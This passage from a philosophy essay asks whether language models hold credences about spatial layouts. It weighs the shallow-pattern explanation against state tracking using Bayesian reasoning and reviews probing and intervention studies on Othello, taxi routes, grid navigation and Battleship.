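A quasi-representation is something that would count as a representation if it were about something. Suppose the cracks in a wall happen to match the streets of a city. They are not about the city, since nobody drew them and nothing connects them to it, but a visitor could use a copy of them to find the station. The 2026 argument concludes only that a successful AI system contains structures of this kind. Rowbottom and his co-authors apply the argument to GraphCast, a global weather forecasting system. They consider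 its conclusion more plausible because it is weaker, and they think even anti-realists about science could accept it.

Neither argument obviously carries over to language models. Kieval (2026) argues in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* that when scientists apply a generic network with few theoretical constraints, the result falls short of scientific representation. Adding such constraints can make up the difference. AlphaFold 2 has some, including geometric rules that any possible protein must obey, whereas nobody builds the geometry of rooms into an ordinary language model. But Kieval is writing about what scientists can represent by using a network. A network's internal states might represent things for use in its own processing without meeting that standard.

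If the arguments do carry over, the 2024 version would show that a model that navigates well probably represents the building, but not that it believes anything about the building or is more confident about some rooms than others. The 2026 version would show even less, because a quasi-representation need not be about anything, whereas a credence is always a credence that something is the case, such as that the key is in the left room.

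## Do statistical patterns compete with credences as an explanation, and are they simpler?

Keeling and Street, citing Bender and colleagues, object that statistical patterns in language might explain a model's navigation without any credences. Whether this objection works depends on what the patterns are, since human brains also register patterns and people still have credences.

### The case for statistical patterns

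Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argue that models such as BERT and GPT-3 do not intend to communicate anything, and that their text reflects no picture of the world or of what a reader might be thinking, because nothing in their training data involved telling another person what they thought. If the text seems to mean something, that is because readers bring their own understanding of language to it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that this was only one part of a broad critique of the size of models, the sources of their data and the harms of humanlike text. Other people later reused the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a general account of what language models are.

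Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a fuller case about more recent models and try to explain why their answers so often look like inferences to the best explanation. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model might mention a weak battery and thickened engine oil, then say that the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic could give the same answer after comparing the two explanations. According to Floridi and his co-authors, the model makes no such comparison. It has absorbed many written explanations of car trouble, which often end by naming the most likely cause.

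They make a similar point about smoke and fire. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire in the world, whereas a model outputs "fire" because its training data often presents the two words as effect and cause. The model will still answer correctly when asked what might have caused the smoke, because it has learned the causal relation as an association between words. I find this the most persuasive part of their case. People have written so much about the world that associations between words might be enough for much of what looks like knowledge of it. That writing includes many directions, descriptions of houses and transcripts of text games, which might help a model navigate.

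Floridi and his co-authors also address the fact that language models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They compare the model to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format, but gets stuck when the problem has an unfamiliar twist. They also deny that the hidden reasoning a model such as GPT-5.1 writes before it answers makes a fundamental difference, because it consists of more predicted tokens. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that the comparison with parrots no longer fits models of this kind.

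### How a model was trained and what it learned

"It's just statistical patterns" can mean two things. It can mean that developers trained the model to predict tokens (the training description), which is true of every model discussed here. It can also mean that the model succeeds through surface regularities in text without representing the situation the text describes (the shallow-pattern hypothesis). The hypothesis might be false of some models, or true of a model on some tasks and false on others.

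In the earlier text game with four rooms, a player can infer, without being told, that the study is east of the hall. Suppose a model also gives the right answer. It may have learned which direction words tend to follow others in passages like this, or it may have learned to work out where the rooms are. Training on next-token prediction could have rewarded either, since people who describe buildings usually describe layouts that are possible. We therefore can't tell which the model does just from knowing that it was trained this way.

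Floridi and his co-authors sometimes move from one claim to the other. They describe how a model samples each word from a probability distribution, and they conclude that the process is "driven solely by data correlations", with no reference to a model of the world. But sampling is only the last step. It doesn't settle how the network arrived at the probabilities, and a network could arrive at them by working out where the rooms are. The inference looks like an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

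Millière and Buckner also describe a more careful sceptical view, which holds that language models interpolate, meaning that they do well on tasks similar enough to their training examples and perform unreliably on tasks further away. This is a claim about what models have learned, so researchers can test it. It does not require models to work like the machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up replies in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Language models differ from that machine because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

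In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of the parrot claim, according to which surface patterns, such as how often tokens occur together, ultimately explain what a model does. They described invented languages to several models without examples of correct output, and chose rules that made the correct output unlike ordinary text.

One of their experiments used pairs of letters that are rare in English. Each model wrote stories under three conditions:

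- It wrote an ordinary English story.
- It saw a list of the rare pairs, but still had to write an ordinary English story.
- It saw the same list as the building blocks of a new language, and had to write a story in that language.

If models only repeated the prompt, the conditions with the list should have produced similar stories. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0% without the list, 0.2% with the list and an instruction to write in English, and 57% with the list and an instruction to write in the new language. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, did much worse. Its stories in the new language were not reliably different from those it wrote after only seeing the list. Some models still produced exact matches in a harder experiment, where the correct translations shared no characters with the prompt.

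A sceptic could reply that the models had read many grammar books and learned how a description of a language relates to samples of it. But a pattern that relates what a rule means to what follows from it is not a surface regularity. Zimmerman and her co-authors point out that almost anything is pattern matching if we allow patterns at any level of abstraction. Their results are good evidence against the claim that surface patterns explain everything models do, but they don't show whether a model that navigates a building represents it.

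### Do the explanations compete?

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski and colleagues set out two conditions that an explanation must meet to make a mental explanation of a model's behaviour superfluous:

- **Competition:** accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one.
- **Better explanation:** the debunking explanation is better than the mental one, for instance because it is simpler.

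They think many familiar objections fail the competition condition. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks it will probably rain. A neuroscientist could in principle explain the same movement in terms of neurons and muscles. Most of us would still think the woman had an opinion about the weather, because we accept that one action can have explanations at different levels. Someone who says that a language model is only multiplying matrices therefore has to explain why this rules out mental states when the activity of neurons does not. Otherwise the same reasoning would show that people have no mental states either.

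Some philosophers think the explanations compete even for people. If the neurons are enough to cause the movement, there seems to be nothing left for the woman's opinion to cause. Grzankowski and his co-authors acknowledge this view, but note that many philosophers would rather accept that the movement has more than one sufficient cause than deny that what people think affects what they do. Either way, the problem is no worse for language models than for people.

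However, the comparison with neurons shows only that a low-level description of a model is compatible with the model having credences, not that it has any. We can also describe a pocket calculator at several levels, none of which includes a degree of belief.

The training description doesn't compete with credences either. Grzankowski and his co-authors point out that "predict the next token" covers very different tasks. Predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. The training objective gives no reason to think that a model can't learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, though it might fail to.

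They accept that facts about training sometimes compete with a mental explanation. For example, the training data contains many people's reports of conscious experience, and this plausibly explains in full why models can produce such reports. We could say the same about "I'm 80% sure". Navigating a new building is different, because the training data contains no description of it for the model to imitate. To explain the model's success there, it is not enough to describe the training. We also have to say what the model learned that carries over to an unfamiliar building.

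Navigation also involves a series of predictions. Lin describes how software can treat a model's output as a move in an environment and put the result of that move into the next prompt. This loop can function as a decision-making controller, even though the model predicts tokens at every step.

The shallow-pattern hypothesis competes with credences as an explanation of a particular success. If surface regularities alone produced the model's directions, degrees of belief about the building did not. The model might still have credences that it used for something else or did not use at all.

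Bender and her co-authors make the stronger claim that a model's training rules out certain mental explanations even as candidates. Grzankowski and his co-authors reply that a model might learn to represent what people think because this helps it predict what they write. It might also learn this when developers train it to produce responses that people prefer. To defend the stronger claim, a sceptic would have to show that models don't represent what people think, and evidence for a negative claim like that is hard to find.

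*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which Keeling and Street wrote with two co-authors, concludes that the conditions for debunking are harder to satisfy "than is often realised". This is consistent with their 2024 objection, because the argument for credences and the argument for debunking them can both fail. In 2024 they asked whether spatial reasoning establishes that models have credences, and anyone who thinks it does has to show that credences are the best explanation. In 2025 they and their co-authors asked whether facts about training and mechanism make mental explanations superfluous, and there the sceptic has to show that the alternative is better. But after the 2025 paper, anyone who presses the 2024 objection has to say which statistical patterns they mean, and why a model that relied on them would not need credences.

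### What does simplicity count?

Sceptics usually say that their explanation is better because it is simpler. They argue that if training already explains what a model does, mental states are extra entities we don't need. But whether their explanation is simpler depends on what we count.

The two explanations are equally simple if we count physical parts, because a model has the same network and parameters whether or not it has credences. On a functionalist view, a credence is a state of that network, so attributing credences to the model doesn't add a component.

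If we count kinds of state, shallow patterns are the simplest explanation. The state-tracking hypothesis adds states that represent the building, and the credence hypothesis also requires those states to come in degrees.

The explanation that the model represents the building can be simpler, if we measure simplicity by how much it takes to describe what the model does. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) discusses a similar issue about animals. An animal might respond to another animal's closed eyes, its turned head and a barrier in front of it as three unrelated cues, or it might treat all three as situations in which the other animal can't see. Suppose each cue affects four kinds of behaviour. Linking every cue to every behaviour separately takes 12 rules. If the cues all lead to one internal state, and that state affects the four behaviours, we need only seven. The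 second description posits an extra state but is shorter. Researchers still disagree about which is right for animals.

A building with 20 rooms has 380 possible trips from one room to another. We could describe a model's directions by listing a route for each trip, or by listing the 20 rooms' positions and a method for finding routes. If someone adds a room, the list of routes grows by 40 and the list of positions by one. But if we only ask the model for one route, a memorised route is the shorter description.

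This way of counting doesn't favor credences when the directions are exact. A model with a degree of confidence that each of the 20 rooms is in each of 20 squares would need 400 numbers, while a model with a definite map would need only 20 positions to give the same directions.

The simpler description is also not always the true one. A network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for many separate patterns, and it might learn them even if a single rule would be simpler. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between lovely explanations, which are simple and unifying, and likely ones, which are probably true. We would need a reason to think training favours simple solutions before treating an explanation's loveliness as evidence that a model works that way.

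### When should we prefer the more informative explanation?

Grzankowski and his co-authors argue that simplicity should decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. They think the simpler explanations of what models do are often much less informative.

Their example is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? If a model answers "in the basket" because it can work out what other people believe, we should expect it to do well on other tests of this ability. If we are told only that the model predicts tokens, we have no idea what to expect, because we can say it was predicting tokens whether or not it answers correctly. Similarly, we can explain everything people do as matter in motion, but this doesn't help us predict any of it.

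The shallow-pattern hypothesis predicts that the model will fail when researchers change small details of the test. A sceptic might reply that their explanation therefore makes a prediction, but the training description is equally compatible with success and failure.

The shallow-pattern hypothesis can become uninformative too. Floridi and his co-authors attribute a model's successes to patterns in the training data and its failures to problems unlike any training example. This explanation would fit any set of results unless we can say in advance which problems are unlike the training data. Grzankowski and his co-authors note that it is unclear how different a problem has to be to count as new. Changing the names in a Sally-Anne story is probably not enough to make it a new problem.

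A more informative hypothesis also has a disadvantage, which Karl Popper and later Bas van Fraassen pointed out. If one hypothesis includes everything in another and adds something, it can't be more probable:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Suppose we think there is a 0.5 probability that a model navigates by representing a building and, if it does, a 0.4 probability that credences about the building help guide it. The probability that it navigates by using such credences is then only 0.2. The training description has a probability of nearly 1, because it contains so little information. Van Fraassen concluded that the information a theory provides is not a reason to believe it.

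McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, reply that this reasoning would stop us from believing anything we weren't certain of. Suppose your pizza is missing from the fridge, and your roommate often eats pizza in the morning. Believing that your roommate ate it makes it less probable that all your beliefs are true, but it would be odd to refuse to believe it for that reason.

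Van Fraassen's point also applies only when one hypothesis contains the other. Rivals are different, and a more informative rival can end up more probable because it predicts the evidence better. In McCain and Poston's example, one explanation starts with a probability of 0.3 and its only rival with 0.7. The first gives each of two facts a probability of 0.9, and the rival gives each of them 0.3. If the facts are independent given either explanation, learning both raises the probability of the first explanation to

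(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

State tracking and shallow patterns are rivals in this sense, so van Fraassen's point gives us no reason to prefer shallow patterns. The point matters more for the step from state tracking to credences, because someone who is convinced that a model represents a building still needs evidence that the representation comes in degrees. But van Fraassen allows that we can accept a theory for research without believing it, so a researcher could use credences as a working hypothesis in the meantime.

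### What do failures on altered tasks show?

The most common argument for shallow patterns is that models fail when researchers change a task slightly. Grzankowski and his co-authors call this the robustness strategy, and they illustrate it with a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests. If she then does no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor should start to wonder whether she memorised the answers. The argument about models has the same form:

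1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed across the tasks for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. Therefore, we should be less confident that the ability explains its successes.

This is itself an inference to the best explanation, so it depends on there being no equally good explanation of the failure. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A person who can add may still get a sum wrong when tired or distracted. Similarly, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The software may split the word into tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model does not receive the individual letters and could get the answer wrong even if it can count.

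Some failures also resemble human ones. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon at the hospital says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer when researchers changed the story so that the mother died in the crash. Similarly, people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although Noah built the ark. They match the question to a familiar one too quickly, but we don't conclude that they can't reason.

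A model can also be competent at a task if its method differs from ours. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, imagine a model that has learned a general but non-human way to add numbers. They think this model can add, whereas one with a giant table of memorised sums can't, because the table is no use for a sum that isn't in it.

These replies are reasonable, but they can be overused. If we can blame every failure on performance, then no result would count against the hypothesis that the model has the ability, and that hypothesis becomes as uninformative as the training description. We should therefore be able to test each excuse separately. If tokens are the problem with "strawberry", a model should do better when we put spaces between the letters. If it doesn't, its failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. Millière and Buckner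 add that performance can also overstate competence, for instance when the test questions were in the training data.

### A comparison with odds

We can use odds to see how much a result on an altered task should matter. Suppose we start with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of shallow patterns over state tracking. Like base rates, starting odds are hard to justify, and these are only for illustration. For each result, we multiply the odds by the probability of that result under shallow patterns, divided by its probability under state tracking.

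If both hypotheses predict success on a familiar navigation task equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even an impressive success leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

Now suppose that researchers design two new variants. A model that relies on shallow patterns would pass each with probability 0.2, and a model that tracks the state of the building would pass each with probability 0.8. If the model passes both, and the results are independent given either hypothesis, the odds become

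(4/1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) = 1/4.

State tracking is now four times as probable as shallow patterns. If the model fails both, the odds in favour of shallow patterns rise to 64 to 1, and if it passes one and fails the other, they stay at 4 to 1.

Independence matters here. If the second variant is so similar to the first that any model passing one will pass the other, the second pass adds no evidence, and the odds would move only to 1 to 1.

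The calculation also leaves out any explanation we haven't thought of, so state tracking could be, in van Fraassen's phrase, the best of a bad lot. For example, the model might have many spatial shortcuts that each work for some layouts. These would be more than regularities of wording, but the model would not represent the building as a whole. Suppose shallow patterns, state tracking and shortcuts have starting weights of 4, 1 and 5, and a model with shortcuts would pass each variant with probability 0.5. After two passes, the odds of shallow patterns to state tracking are still 1 to 4, but state tracking has a probability of only about 0.31 because shortcuts have about 0.61.

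Even if state tracking wins, this does not show that the model has credences. A model with a definite map could pass both variants.

### Why internal evidence may discriminate better

It is also hard to know whether figures like 0.2 and 0.8 are right. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* (2026), an abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this is a particular problem for language models. How probable a success is under a hypothesis depends partly on factors that have nothing to do with the ability in question. If a stands for these factors, then

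P(pass|H) = Σ P(pass|H, a) P(a|H),

where the sum runs over the different values that a could take.

Psychologists know a fair amount about the relevant factors in people, such as attention, motivation and the limits of working memory. They also have strong evidence from neuroscience and evolutionary biology about how people are likely to solve a task. Researchers know much less about which methods a language model is likely to have learned, or how much the format of a prompt, the division of text into tokens and the training data affect the results.

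For example, suppose that a state-tracking model passes a variant with probability 0.9 if the wording causes no trouble and 0.1 if it does. Its overall probability of passing is 0.8 if the chance of trouble is 1 in 8, and 0.5 if the chance is 1 in 2. The table shows how the starting odds of 4 to 1 change in each case, assuming that trouble with one variant is independent of trouble with the other and that a shallow-pattern model still passes each with probability 0.2.

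| Result on the two variants | Odds of shallow patterns to state tracking, if trouble is unlikely (0.8) | The same odds, if trouble is common (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 1 to 4 | 1 to 1.6 |
| Passes one | 4 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Fails both | 64 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If problems often keep a model from showing its competence, its failures are weaker evidence against state tracking, as the reply from competence and performance suggests. But its successes are then also weaker evidence for state tracking.

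The ICML abstract argues that evidence from inside a model can distinguish between hypotheses that behavioural evidence cannot. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that correctly assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model may have identified "keys" as the subject, or it may have used a shortcut. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is strong evidence that the model was using that information.

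Researchers could do something similar with a building. If a model tracks where the rooms are, they should be able to find the study's position in its internal activity, change it, and see the model give directions to the new position. A model that relied only on the wording would have no such position to change. The two hypotheses would then predict very different results, and those results would depend less on how the researchers phrased the question. To find evidence of credences, they would have to change how strongly the model favoured one position over another and see whether its choices changed to match.

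*Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes showing that a model's activity contains some information from showing that the model uses it. It reports that most of the evidence about what models can do still comes from behavioural tests. For language models on their own, the evidence from their internal activity is strongest for representations of the world, though only in limited domains such as board games. There is hardly any such evidence yet for models that act as agents, for example by navigating a building.

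## What do language models rely on when they solve spatial tasks?

Much of the evidence about board games comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may flip several times, so a player has to keep track of the discs' current colours to know which moves are legal.

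### A board inside a model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello. Each game was represented only as a list of squares, with no rules, colours or picture of the board. After training, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate on games not in its training data was only 0.02%.

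They then trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained model, so the low error rate was not due to the probes alone. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes also work if they are trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

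To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited its activity until the probe read a different disc on one square, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

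This is strong evidence against the shallow-pattern hypothesis for this model. The training data contained no games that passed through an impossible position, so the model could not have learned which moves usually follow one. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use the Othello experiments to argue that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence that models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

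The Othello model was trained only on lists of moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board as well as the game. For models trained on ordinary text, the best-known result is Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's finding that linear probes can read information about place and time. But a model might store where Paris is because many texts mention it, which wouldn't show that it can keep track of its position in a building it has just read about.

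### Good directions and a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their data included 4,580 intersections, and each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from slightly altered shortest routes, and a third from random walks. Between new pairs of places, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

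All three models nearly always chose a legal next turn, but this is weaker evidence of a good map than it seems. Vafa and his co-authors imagine a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high. Columns would so rarely be full that a program could pick them at random, without using any information about the board, and still make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore looked at longer stretches of each route. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible afterwards. On a score where the true map gets 1, the shortest-route model got 0.10, the altered-route model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50. The map they drew from the random-walk model's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's,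 the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The models also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 93% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 51% of the time with three-quarters replaced.

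This looks like clear evidence for the shallow-pattern hypothesis, since the models did very well on familiar routes and much worse when something changed. Vafa and his co-authors concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

### A second look at the taxi models

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi models and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They could use that model's activity to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, and usually to predict which intersection a given turn would lead to.

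To see whether the model used this map, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one turn from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached the first, they edited the model's activity to represent the second. In 200 tests, the model chose the correct turn for the second intersection 93% of the time. It did so only 8% of the time when they edited in a random intersection, and never without an edit.

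They found a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. Setting it to north made the taxi go north. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The model's routes implied such a strange map at least partly because the model sometimes misrepresented the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. On long rides, while the taxi is still far from its destination, the pattern for its true position gets weaker, and the pattern for another intersection can take over. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Such rides were very rare in training but more common in the tests. When Beckmann and his co-authors strengthened the correct pattern after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose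 from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. So misrepresenting the taxi's position explains some of the model's failures on detours, though perhaps not all.

In the two models trained on shortest routes, by contrast, the researchers could read the taxi's position with 90% accuracy at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and teleporting rarely worked. Both still had a goal compass. A model can therefore give excellent directions without a good map of the intersections, perhaps by combining a sense of direction with what it has learned about common routes.

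If we judged the models only by their mistakes and successes, we would underestimate the random-walk model's map and overestimate the shortest-route model's. The evidence now favours state tracking in the random-walk model. The shortest-route model is harder to classify, because the direction of a destination is spatial information and not just a regularity in the text, but it falls well short of a map.

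*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites two studies of small transformers trained on mazes. One found parts of a network that specialised in tracking which squares are next to each other, and the other concluded that such models build and use an internal representation of the maze.

### Could many local rules be enough?

A model that does well in a domain may have learned many rules that each cover a few cases. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for signs of this by training models further on new tasks. They reasoned that a model that has learned the structure of a domain should rely on that structure when learning a new task from only a few examples.

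Researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton could have worked out from the same orbits, but it did badly. The formula that best matched its predictions was different in each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out the distance between the planet and its sun.

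Researchers ran a similar test with Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained models on a small number of labelled games. If a model relies on the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for one that had never seen the game. The trained models tended to group together different boards with the same legal moves. Some models that learned to draw the board got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

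Vafa and his co-authors connect this with two studies from 2024, by jylin04 and colleagues and by Nikankin and colleagues, which looked inside models trained on Othello and mathematics. Both found collections of narrow rules, which they called "bags of heuristics". One such rule might be that if Black plays C4 and already has a disc on E4, a white disc on D4 turns black. A model with enough rules like this could get most boards right without learning the general rule about trapped discs.

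This can be reconciled with the earlier Othello experiments, where editing the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves. A model could use many local rules to work out the board and then use the board to choose a move. Further training also changes a model, so the 2025 results might show that it learns new tasks in an unexpected way, not that it had no board to begin with. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model also gives similar patterns to intersections with the same legal turns, although it has an accurate map. The similarity helps, because the model can mistake one intersection for another and still make a legal turn.

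Local rules like these are a real example of shortcuts that could compete with both shallow patterns and a complete map as an explanation of how models solve spatial tasks. They could explain much of the models' success on ordinary layouts, but we should expect them to fail on unusual ones.

### What happens inside a language model on a grid?

The models discussed so far mostly learned from moves or positions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. This model is closer to the GPT-4 example that Keeling and Street discuss. It was given a grid drawn in text, between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, and moved towards a goal one step at a time, with the whole grid visible throughout.

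Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance. This is some evidence that it did not rely on particular familiar layouts. But the researchers put a key in some grids that had no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it closer to the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a learned association affected the model's route even though it could clearly find the goal.

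A small neural network probe correctly identified up to 75.7% of squares on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. It was worse at finding walls. On average across grid sizes, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map decoded from the model's activity, so perhaps the model was navigating sensibly with an inaccurate map.

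The editing experiments give less support to this idea. Changing the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, did not affect the model's moves. Edits worked only when the researchers changed every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing all the activity at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, so the success of that edit is weak evidence that an internal map guides the model's moves. The researchers say they have not established a causal link.

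The map was also harder to read after the model had written out its reasoning. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may work out much of its route in the text it writes, and then need less of the map to choose a move.

### How well do current models do?

These experiments used fairly small models, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity to run them. The evidence about the strongest models comes mainly from tests of behaviour. One such test, ARC-AGI-3 from the organisation ARC Prize, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments, and the model must work out how they function. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%.

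Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup by September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 99.9% on an adapted setup.

On the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. A model may therefore score low on the standard setup because it lost its earlier work rather than because it couldn't understand the game.

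GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down logical rules for how unfamiliar games worked and invented a shorthand for them. It is hard to see how surface regularities in text could explain this, so the results count heavily against the shallow-pattern hypothesis for these tasks. They are weaker evidence about what the network represents internally, because the model kept some of its information about the game in written notes. They also don't favour credences over definite rules. A player could consider several possible rules and discard each one when a move refuted it, without being more confident of some than of others.

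### What about hidden or uncertain information?

Few tests use uncertain or partial information, and only those bear on whether models have credences. Some of them can be solved by just listing the possibilities. In the 2024 taxi paper, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled who sat where. Different sets of clues that leave the same arrangements open should allow exactly the same further statements, but GPT-4 often treated such sets differently, scoring 0.21 where a perfect reasoner would score 1. GPT-4 is now an old model, and even a perfect score would not require treating any arrangement as more likely than another.

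The three-room test by Zhang and colleagues involves more uncertainty, because models had to decide where to look. GPT-5.2 scored 72.0% on questions about the rooms after exploring them itself, but 90.4% when it read observations that a simple program had collected. It often stopped exploring too soon. To measure how much a model had found out, the researchers counted the positions that its observations left open for each object. If there are N objects, each with M possible positions at the start, and C_i positions are still possible for object i, the score is

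1 − (log₂ C_1 + … + log₂ C_N) / (N log₂ M).

For example, if one object could be in any of 64 positions and the observations rule out all but 8, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The score depends on what the model has observed, not on how confident it is about the remaining 8 positions.

The closest thing to a test of graded confidence is a version of the game Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025). One player searched for ships on an 8 by 8 grid. On each turn, the player could fire at a square or put a yes-or-no question to a partner who could see the ships. Suppose four arrangements of the ships are still possible and equally likely. If three of them have a ship on B4 and two have one on C5, the chance of a hit is 0.75 at B4 and 0.5 at C5. A player who only knew that both squares might contain a ship would have no reason to prefer B4.

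Good questions depend on probabilities too. If p is the probability that the true answer is yes, and the partner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected information from a question is

H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about something with probability x. With a perfectly reliable partner, a question with a 50% chance of a yes provides 1 bit, while one with a 10% chance provides about 0.47. If the partner is wrong 10% of the time, the first question provides only about 0.53 bits.

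Llama-4-Scout did only slightly better than firing at random, and 18.5% of its questions could not have given it any new information. GPT-5 matched or exceeded the average person. The researchers then added a program that sampled possible arrangements of the ships, estimated the probabilities and used them to choose questions and shots. With this help, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%, and it beat GPT-5 in 67% of games. Since the program did the calculations, the improvement is no evidence that Llama-4-Scout had accurate credences of its own.

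GPT-5's results fit the credence hypothesis better than success on a fully visible grid does, because good play depends on which squares are more likely to contain a ship. But GPT-5 might have used rules of thumb, such as firing next to a hit. To rule these out, researchers would need to test it on boards where following the rules would lead to different shots than following the probabilities. They would also need to look inside the model, which they did not do here.

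Developers can also train a model to express degrees of certainty. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes a system for playing text games. One model records the current location, the connections between rooms and the state of objects, and rates its certainty on a scale. Another part of the system chooses the actions. The developers first taught the model to use the scale by training it on examples from GPT 5.4 mini, then improved its reports with reinforcement learning. So a model can learn to produce graded reports about a building, but this doesn't show that models without such training have graded states.

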